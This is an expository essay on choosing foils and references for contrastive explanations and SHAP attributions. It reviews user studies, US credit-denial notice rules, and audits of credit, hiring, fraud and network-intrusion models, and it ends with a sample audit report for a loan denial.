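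Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, 50 times per story. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Random guessing would match about 5. Newer models may do better, but even the models that often matched people's most common choice predicted the spread of people's answers poorly. Besch and Gerstenberg measured this with cross-entropy, where lower scores are better. The models scored between 1.65 and 2.63, while one half of the participants predicted the other half with a score of 0.86. A program that chose each option equally often would score 1.10, better than all four models. The models gave too little weight to interpretations that many people chose.

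The questioners in these stories were fictional, so the experiment could measure how much participants agreed about the foil but not whether they guessed correctly. Participants also chose from a short list instead of coming up with foils themselves. Even so, they disagreed enough that a system which picks the most popular foil without saying so would often use a different foil from the one some of its users had in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask chatbots why-questions.

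A system can also avoid guessing which foil the user has in mind by covering every possible one. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, does this for software agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you do that?" lists six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent gives only two reasons: its own card was available, and it prefers using its own. If the user names no foil, the agent gives every reason relevant to at least one possible foil. This is safer than guessing, but it loses some of the brevity that makes contrastive answers attractive.

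### Shorter explanations

Winikoff also tested these answers on people. He found some evidence that people said they preferred contrastive answers, and that such answers increased their self-reported trust, understanding and confidence that the system was correct. Giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's explanations change when they are given a foil. The study used 100 short biographies of people in five medical professions. Three annotators marked the words that explained why a biography described, say, a surgeon, and three marked the words that explained why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. Annotators marked an average of 4 words with a foil and 8 without one. In one surgeon's biography, they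 marked "medical degree", which a physician would also have, only when there was no foil.

Yet the words annotators marked with a foil overlapped with those marked without one about as much as different annotators' words overlapped when they answered the same question. Eberle and colleagues also found that contrastive and ordinary attributions from language models matched the annotators' choices about equally well. In a separate test on film reviews that were either positive or negative, the two kinds of attribution were almost identical, as expected when there is only one possible foil.

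Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. But the annotators who saw no foil may have had one in mind, so the result doesn't show that they explained without any contrast. It is still evidence against the claim that contrastive attributions resemble human explanations more closely than non-contrastive ones do. It provides little evidence about whether contrastive attributions are useful, because no one had to use them to make a decision.

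### Learning from a predicted mistake

The best evidence that contrasts help people comes from Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues' *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). They analysed results from 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and inactive, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Most people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggests Pilates.

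Each participant made five choices alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's suggestion with a *unilateral* explanation, which listed everything in favour of the suggestion. The other three saw contrastive explanations, which covered only the differences between the suggestion and a foil. In one of these groups the foil was the mistake that a model of human choices predicted, in another it was an exercise picked at random, and in the third it was the participant's own first answer.

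Buçinca and colleagues measured learning by the share of correct answers in the last five choices, adjusted for the first five.

| Condition | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 47% |

The group whose explanations used the predicted mistake as the foil outscored the unilateral group by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.35), or 0.4 of a question out of five. The other two contrastive groups did not do significantly better than the unilateral group. The predicted-foil group also scored higher than the random-foil group, though the difference fell just short of significance (*d* = 0.26, p = 0.09). This suggests that a contrast works best when it addresses an error people are likely to make.

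The contrast did not improve participants' decisions while they had the AI's help. They were right 56 per cent of the time with the predicted foil and 58 per cent with the unilateral explanation, a difference well within the range of chance. When the AI was wrong, they followed it 58 per cent of the time with either explanation. The design left little room for improvement in those cases, because the foil was wrong too.

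Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about attributions. First, unlike the unilateral screen, the contrastive screen told participants what many people would choose, so some of the learning may have come from this hint. Second, participants learned about exercise rather than how the AI worked. A model's explanation can teach someone to choose better exercises without helping them notice a fault in the model.

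Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how much participants learned and how competent they felt. Participants who saw the contrast with their own first answer learned about as much as those who saw the predicted foil, but felt less competent.

### Predicting what a language model will say

Yin and Neubig tested something closer to judging a model by asking ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 would choose to continue a sentence. The students made 4,000 predictions, some with no explanation and others with an ordinary or contrastive attribution. GPT-2 chose the wrong word in half of the sentences, so a student who always picked the correct word would have predicted its choice only half the time.

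| Explanation | Correct predictions | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanation rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Zeroing, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Zeroing, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrast improved predictions by about 1.5 percentage points, which was borderline significant (p = 0.050). The share of students who rated the zeroing method's explanations as useful rose much more, by 18 points. Judging the contrast by these ratings would greatly overestimate how much it improved predictions.

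The conditions favoured the contrast, since the foil was always the other word on the screen and the students never had to work out which alternative was relevant. Even then, when GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an auditor would be most interested, the students did barely better than chance, and Yin and Neubig found no significant gain from the contrast (p = 0.46).

### Eight kinds of Shapley value

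Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of reference and value function affects people who use SHAP-style scores at work. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 risk reviews of cases such as possibly fraudulent card payments. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but most of the others knew about machine learning. The cases came from five data sets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health, with two types of model for each data set.

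For every case, participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues varied how they filled in absent features, but kept the look of the screen the same.

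Two of the eight formulations include a contrast with another outcome. The *counterfactual* formulation takes the missing values from altered inputs that would have received a different result. The *filtered conditional* formulation takes them from real cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range. Similarly, Merrick and Taly recommend comparing a rejected borrower with accepted ones.

Before testing with participants, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues evaluated each formulation on technical measures. *Sparsity* is how strongly the attribution scores concentrate on a few features. *Contrastivity* is how much the scores change when an altered input gets the other decision, and *sensitivity* is how much they change when the input changes slightly, both relative to the change in the output. For these three measures, the table gives average ranks among the eight formulations, where 1 is best. *Insertion*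 measures how quickly the model's certainty recovers as features are restored in order of importance, and higher values are better.

| Formulation | Source of absent features | Sparsity | Contrastivity | Sensitivity | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | 3.97 | 4.40 | 4.10 | 0.88 |
| Mean | averages | 4.39 | 4.65 | 5.21 | 0.83 |
| Uniform | any value in the range, equally likely | 5.25 | 6.09 | 2.81 | 0.76 |
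| Marginal | cases from the data | 4.40 | 4.14 | 3.66 | 0.75 |
| Joint-marginal | each feature drawn separately from the data | 4.98 | 5.38 | 3.51 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | cases that match on the features present | 5.68 | 3.92 | 4.73 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual | altered inputs with another outcome | 5.17 | 5.94 | 5.21 | 0.77 |
| Filtered conditional | cases with outputs in a chosen range | 2.15 | 1.47 | 6.77 | 0.95 |

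The filtered conditional formulation came first on sparsity, contrastivity and insertion, but it was the least stable when inputs changed slightly. The zero reference did best on a related test that removes the most important features first. Someone with only these figures would have had good reason to pick the filtered conditional formulation.

The participants' results were very different. The next table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy and confidence are compared with seeing no explanation, and clarity with the average explanation.

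| Formulation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the formulations reliably improved accuracy or saved time on the slowest reviews, but several made people more confident. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the chance of a higher confidence rating from 50 to about 61 per cent. The contrastive formulations did no better than the others. Participants tended to find the filtered conditional one confusing, and the counterfactual one raised their confidence without making them more accurate.

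When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared individual explanations, they found that none of the technical measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that people find short explanations easier to use.

These results count against choosing a contrastive formulation to help analysts. They don't settle whether *stating* the contrast would help, because the screen, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe it, did not show participants what the scores compared the case with. Participants had no way to tell whether a bar compared a payment with all payments or only with those the model classified as safe, which may be partly why the filtered conditional scores confused them.

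The accuracy results also don't rule out real effects. For the filtered conditional formulation, the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.54 to 1.15, so the formulation could have made decisions considerably worse or slightly better. Five professionals are also too few to show whether experts respond differently from everyone else.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign of this bias, but it doesn't show that the explanations led people to follow wrong advice more often. Participants made many more mistakes when the model's score was further from the truth, which could mean that they followed the model or that the cases were hard for both people and models.

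Other recent experiments, which did not test contrastive explanations, found similar patterns. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Adding an explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent. The study had only about 27 participants, judging by its reported statistics. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which measured reliance in about 320 participants, found that people followed a model's predictions more often when a neutrally worded explanation came with them, with no significant change in accuracy.

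### From lay users to auditors

People affected by a decision often expected a different one, like the loan applicant who assumed that the bank offered smaller loans. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that people learn more when a contrast addresses their mistake. But their method depends on predicting that mistake well, which they did by collecting other people's answers to similar questions.

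Auditors often look for faults that nobody has predicted. If they knew which foil would expose a fault, they would already have found much of it. So the learning benefit gives little reason to expect a single well-chosen foil to help an auditor, except perhaps in training new auditors to avoid common misreadings of a model.

Contrastive explanations are brief because they leave out some reasons. An applicant with one foil in mind has little use for those reasons, but an auditor may need them, as with the influence of dialect in the content filter example.

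The finding that explanations can seem more helpful than they are is more likely to apply to auditors. It held for members of the public choosing exercises, machine-learning students predicting words and people reviewing financial cases, so technical knowledge does not seem to prevent the problem. An auditor's increased confidence after reading an attribution is therefore not evidence about the model.

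The failure to improve accuracy applies less clearly to auditors. In these experiments, people who were scored on accuracy judged individual cases or predicted single words, whereas an auditor judges a whole model and has time to run further tests. A closer test would give auditors some sound models and some with known faults, such as a hidden reliance on sex. Some auditors would see only the scores, and others would see the same scores with the reference and foil. Researchers would then count the faults each group found and the sound models it wrongly rejected.

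## Choosing and reporting the contrast in a safety audit

The bank could truthfully give its loan applicant any of three main reasons for the denial, depending on whom it compared her with. The bank, the applicant, a regulator and an auditor may each prefer a different comparison, so someone has to choose. Under US lending law, for example, lenders have to give reasons for a denial but can largely decide how to find them.

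### Reasons for denying credit in the United States

A US lender that denies someone credit must send an *adverse action notice*, which either gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The requirement dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants learn where they fell short and correct errors in their records.

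Under the rule text quoted in *reg b adverse action*, an online forum thread for bankers, a lender must tell an applicant more than that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, publishes an official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under this interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

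The CFPB describes two methods for selecting the reasons but does not require either. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or it can use the average for all applicants instead. It can also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either method.

For a formula like the bank's, which adds up a separate term for each feature, the applicant's shortfall on each factor is her Shapley value with the comparison group as the reference. Suppose that four people only just passed:

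| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Debt ratio (per cent) | Credit history (years) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 25 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| B | 44 | 45 | 2 | 1.00 |
| C | 36 | 35 | 2 | 1.00 |
| D | 30 | 45 | 5 | 1.20 |

On average, they have an income of 35.5 thousand, a debt ratio of 37.5 per cent and about 2.6 years of credit history. The two methods then rank the applicant's shortcomings in opposite orders:

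| Compared with | Income | Debt ratio | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | −0.275 | −0.300 | −0.188 |
| All applicants | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

The bank's model has only three features, so the bank could list them all. A lender whose model has dozens would have to leave most of them out, so its choice of method could determine which ones the applicant hears about. Only the first method has approval as its foil, because everyone in its comparison group passed. The CFPB's interpretation does not require the lender to tell the applicant which group it used.

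Shanklin and colleagues report that the CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 confirming that lenders using complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons, then withdrew them in 2025 along with much other guidance. A 2026 rule narrowed Regulation B's provisions on discrimination but kept its notice requirements.

European law is less specific about method. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them and are based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Neither article mentions a reference or a foil, but a regulator or court could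 decide that an explanation isn't meaningful without one.

### Which approved applicants?

Even a lender that follows the CFPB's first method must choose which applicants near the passing score to use for comparison. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They simulated credit records and trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict default. The model declined the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. They explained 2,000 of these denials, 400 in each of five runs of the simulation, by comparing each applicant with 50 people who had only just passed.

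They drew one set of 50 at random from everyone just inside the passing score. For the other, they took the 50 people in that range whom the model's trees most often grouped with the applicant, which makes them similar in the respects that affect the model's decision. The applicant's main reason differed between the two sets for 32 per cent of the denials. The median correlation between the two rankings of reasons was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order.

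Errors in the model mattered little by comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the simulation, so they knew the true risk of default and could calculate attributions for it too. With the same references, the main reason was the same for the model and the true risk for 93.2 per cent of applicants. Models built with two other software packages matched the original for 94 to 97 per cent. A lender could therefore do a lot of work to improve its model and still affect the reasons less than by changing the comparison group.

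One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of the credit limit. The scores measure how much each group of characteristics raised the predicted log-odds of default relative to the references.

| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Use of credit cards and credit lines | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
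| Everything else | −0.44 | 0.01 |

The random references used 53 per cent of their credit limits on average, like the applicant, but only 54 per cent of them had any late payments. All the similar references had late payments, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits. Late payments therefore explain most of the difference between the applicant and the random references, while heavy borrowing explains most of the difference from the similar references. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large.

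The same case shows a problem with notices that name a factor without saying how it counted. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the file added 0.40 to the risk in the first comparison, because among people who used a lot of their credit, the simulated risk was lower for those with *new* files. A notice that listed "length of credit history" would probably lead the applicant to think their history was too short.

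The 32 per cent figure comes from simulated data in which the characteristics interact by design. Sudjianto and Burakov also analysed real home-equity loans, but they report no test of changing the references on that data, so the effect on real lenders' notices could be larger or smaller.

### How close should the reference be?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the threshold for approval. The notice explains why the lender denied the application rather than approving it, and applicants who want to improve need to know how they fell short of the standard they had to meet. They apply this argument to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for generating notices. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference between an applicant and an approved profile among the features. It allows a reference near the threshold, but the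 researchers' illustration uses a profile in the most favourable quarter on every feature. An applicant might learn from that comparison why she isn't an excellent customer rather than why the lender denied her application.

This rule doesn't determine which references to use in the credit study, because both groups are close to the threshold. The groups differ in how similar they are to the applicant. Similar references suit an applicant who can't erase an overdue payment and wants to know what else she could change. But they lower the attribution score of any feature they share with her, so a lender that used only similar references could make overdue payments look less important than they are in the model. An auditor should ask for both comparisons.

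A notice can be unhelpful even when the reference is suitable. Shanklin and colleagues imagine that a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and use of credit, so a notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would remove the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

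Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a model adds a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one makes no difference, so neither would appear in the ranking. Reporting the effects of single changes alongside the Shapley values would be safer for an audit.

### Comparisons in hiring, fraud and network security

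An auditor checking for discrimination can ask whether the decision would have been different if the system had treated this person as a member of the favoured group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) therefore uses the group with the higher success rate as the reference, not the average candidate. Suppose a screening system takes 1 point off women's scores and nine in ten candidates are men. Compared with the average candidate, the attribution to sex is −0.9 for a woman and +0.1 for a man. If half the candidates were men, the attributions would be −0.5 and +0.5, although the system treats women exactly as before. With men as the reference, the attribution is −1 for a woman and 0 for a man, whatever the share of men among the candidates.

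Comparing with an average makes the measured effect depend on who else applied. This is a better argument for the paper's choice than the one it gives, which is that a decision that used no protected information could still show an effect when compared with the average. That claim is wrong for a model that really ignores the characteristic, because changing an ignored input has no effect, whatever the reference.

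Fraud analysts often want to know why one transaction has a higher risk score than others like it. Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, compare the transaction with the ten most similar past transactions whose risk scores differ from its own by at least 0.2. For each feature, they subtract the average SHAP score of those ten from the transaction's own, and a language model explains the result in words.

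In one example, a payment had a risk score of 0.93. Without the rule, the language model compared it with payments whose scores also averaged 0.93, and it named the amount as the strongest signal. With the rule, the comparison payments had an average score of 0.38. The amount raised the risk of those payments too, so it no longer explained the difference. The main reasons were now two averages of the customer's recent spending.

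Dou and Cao ran the language model 900 times with their procedure and 900 times without it. All the runs with the procedure used valid references, compared with 1.8 per cent of those without it. But the prompt asked only why the score was "different from other similar transactions" and did not mention the required minimum gap of 0.2, which partly explains the low figure. A fairer conclusion is that a language model asked for a comparison can't be relied on to choose one with a clear difference in outcome. The data were simulated, and no analysts tested the explanations.

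The rule also has two weaknesses. First, a gap of 0.2 may not cross the line between accepting and blocking a payment, so the references may not have received the foil. Second, subtracting one transaction's SHAP scores from another's can give a different result from comparing the two directly. In the model that multiplies two inputs, with zeros as the reference, subtracting the scores of (0, 1) from those of (1, 1) gives each feature 1/2, even though the second feature has the same value in both cases. Using (0, 1) as the reference for (1, 1) gives the first feature all the credit.

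For software that detects attacks on computer networks, the obvious contrast is normal traffic, because an analyst usually wants to know what distinguishes an alarm from it. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, therefore use only harmless traffic as the reference for SHAP. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, another attribution method for neural networks, they replace the usual zeros with a record close to the decision threshold. Comparing an attack with harmless traffic shows what is unusual about it, while comparing it with a borderline record shows what moved it away from the threshold. An analyst who wants to know why the software reported one kind of attack rather than another would need a third comparison, with the other kind of attack.

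An attribution method can create impossible inputs when it combines features of the actual input with those of the reference, even if the reference is sensible. For example, a combined traffic record might have a smallest packet larger than its largest one. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that a method which examines a model only on valid inputs gives the same attribution to any two models that respond identically to those inputs. If the method also uses invalid inputs, it can give the two models different attributions. The researchers therefore repair invalid records before running the model on them for LIME and one version of SHAP.

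Their experiments on four data sets don't show what the reference contributed. For LIME, they changed both the sampling and the repairs, and in six cases where standard LIME had returned the same top features in every run, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575. For SHAP on neural networks, an average measure of how well the scores matched the model's behaviour hardly changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had correlations above 0.9 with each other on three of the data sets, but both explained the same network with the same kind of reference, so their agreement isn't evidence that the reference was a good one.

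### Should a contrast be mandatory?

Auditors could require every attribution to be reported with its reference, or they could require every explanation to have a particular foil. These requirements are easy to confuse, but the first is much easier to defend because SHAP and LIME already use a reference, and Sarpong and Commey's checklist already includes reporting it.

The argument for requiring a foil is that it makes the explanation fit the question. Without one, the language model in the fraud example explained why the payment was risky, when the analyst had asked why it was riskier than others. With a foil, the auditor also knows that only references that received the foil's outcome are eligible.

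Opponents have four good objections.

A company can choose a contrast that makes its model look good. Stating the contrast reveals this but doesn't prevent it. Even if a bank disclosed that it had compared rejected women only with accepted women, an inexperienced reader might be reassured by the score of 0 for sex, without realizing that sex scores 0 because everyone compared is a woman.

*A stated contrast can make the scores look more precise than they are.* Debt leads income by only 0.025 in the comparison with applicants who just passed. If applicant A had not applied, the scores would be −0.333 for income, −0.300 for credit history and −0.133 for debt, and debt would fall from first place to last. A reader who sees a detailed description of the reference may not suspect that one applicant could change which feature ranks first.

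*Contrasts take time to compute and may expose personal data.* In the credit study, each reference requires 64 runs of the model, one for every combination of the six groups of characteristics. Fifty references require 3,200 runs for a single applicant, and a second comparison group doubles this. The references are also real people, so a lender can't print their incomes and debts in a notice. It would have to give the applicant group averages and let the auditor see the records in confidence.

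*A narrow contrast can miss surprises.* Ribeiro and colleagues found that their classifier relied on the word "Posting" by looking at which words mattered in general. Nobody would have thought to choose a contrast that tested for it. This is the strongest reason not to require a foil for every explanation, and it suggests an audit should include some broad comparisons, such as one with the whole population. The auditor can then use narrower contrasts to investigate whatever looks odd.

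### Who should choose, and when?

One remedy for selective choice is to fix the contrast before anyone sees the scores. A regulator could require lenders to compare every rejected applicant with a random sample of those who only just passed. Researchers do the same when they announce the main outcome of a clinical trial in advance. A fixed contrast makes results comparable between companies, but a company that knows the comparison can adjust its model to look good on it. A poor choice of contrast would also affect every report.

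The rule for choosing references has to be precise, because the model may determine who counts as one. When Sudjianto and Burakov rebuilt their credit model with different software, between 78 and 87 per cent of the original references still passed at the same approval rate. "Applicants who only just passed" would therefore describe a partly different group after the rebuild. The lender should keep a list of the reference records it used, so that an auditor can tell whether the reasons changed because of the model or the references.

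Another remedy is to report several contrasts. If the main reason stays the same across them, readers can rely on it more, and if it changes, they learn that there is no single main reason. The two comparisons in the credit study agreed for 68 per cent of the applicants. But several contrasts help only if the report includes every contrast that was tried. A company that tries twenty and publishes three has more room for selection than one that must use a fixed contrast. Too many tables would also make a report hard to read, especially for an applicant.

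Auditors could instead choose the contrast themselves. They are less likely than the company to prefer a flattering one, and they can follow up on surprises that no rule covers. They need to run the model and see the data, because a company that supplies only finished scores has already chosen the contrast. Auditors can be selective too, for instance by searching until they find a comparison that makes the model look bad.

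These remedies work best together. The company reports one contrast fixed in advance, and the auditor adds others and marks them as chosen afterwards. The report includes every contrast either of them calculated. The person affected by the decision should also be able to name her own foil, because she may have expected something neither the company nor the auditor would have thought to test, such as a smaller loan.

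### A model report for the loan denial

The report below explains the loan denial using the four applicants who only just passed as the reference. It contains what an outsider needs to repeat the calculation and judge whether it fits the question.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact | The bank denied the loan. |
| Foil | The bank approves the loan as requested. |
| Reference | Applicants A to D, who scored between 1.0 and 1.2, each with equal weight |
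| Reason for the reference | All four received the foil's outcome and were close to the threshold. The bank chose this rule before calculating any scores. |
| Output score | The bank's credit score: 0.3 for the applicant and 1.063 on average for the references |
| Method | Exact Shapley values; absent features take each reference's values in turn |
| Held fixed | The formula, the threshold of 1.0, and every feature not being replaced; a change in income does not alter the debt ratio |
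| Scores | Debt ratio −0.300, income −0.275, credit history −0.188; total −0.763 |
| Single references | The debt ratio has the largest negative score against A and C, income against B, and credit history against D. |
| Another reference group | Compared with all applicants: credit history −1.2, income −1.0, debt ratio −0.4 |
| Does the ranking survive? | No. The order is reversed. |
| Direct tests | With everything else unchanged, the bank would approve an income of 44 thousand, a debt ratio of 27.5 per cent or a credit history of 4.33 years. |

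An auditor can conclude from this that all three features lowered the applicant's score relative to both groups, but that the bank can't name one as the main reason without also stating a comparison. The reason, given in the entry on single references, is that the people who only just passed did so in different ways, and their average hides this.

The audit includes direct tests because the impossibility theorem shows that attributions do not reliably indicate what a change to the input would do. It states what is held fixed so that the applicant knows a real pay rise might have a different effect.

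This report covers one person, but an auditor has to judge the whole model. To help with that, the bank could produce the same entries for a random sample of denials and state how often the main reason changes when the reference changes, as Sudjianto and Burakov did. If it changes for a third of the applicants, the auditor should be wary of any general claim about why the bank denies loans. The sample would also show whether the main reasons differ between groups, such as men and women with similar finances.

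The applicant needs only a few sentences. The bank could write that, compared with people it only just approved, her debts were higher relative to her income (45 per cent against an average of 37.5 per cent), her income was lower (30 thousand against 35.5 thousand), and her credit history was shorter (2 years against 2.6). It could add the three changes that would each have led to approval. This explanation would be only slightly longer than a bare list of reasons, but it would go beyond what US law requires by stating the comparison and explaining how each factor counted.

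For a language model, the same report needs some of the entries in Nguyen's contract, especially which earlier tokens stay fixed and which parts of the text can receive a score. If an auditor asks why a model refused a request rather than complying, the foil is a set of compliant answers, and the reference could be a similar request that the model answered. The auditor would repeat the calculation with other answered requests and other compliant answers to check whether the ranking stays the same. If a word matters in only one of these comparisons, its score may reflect the chosen example more than the reason the model refuses.
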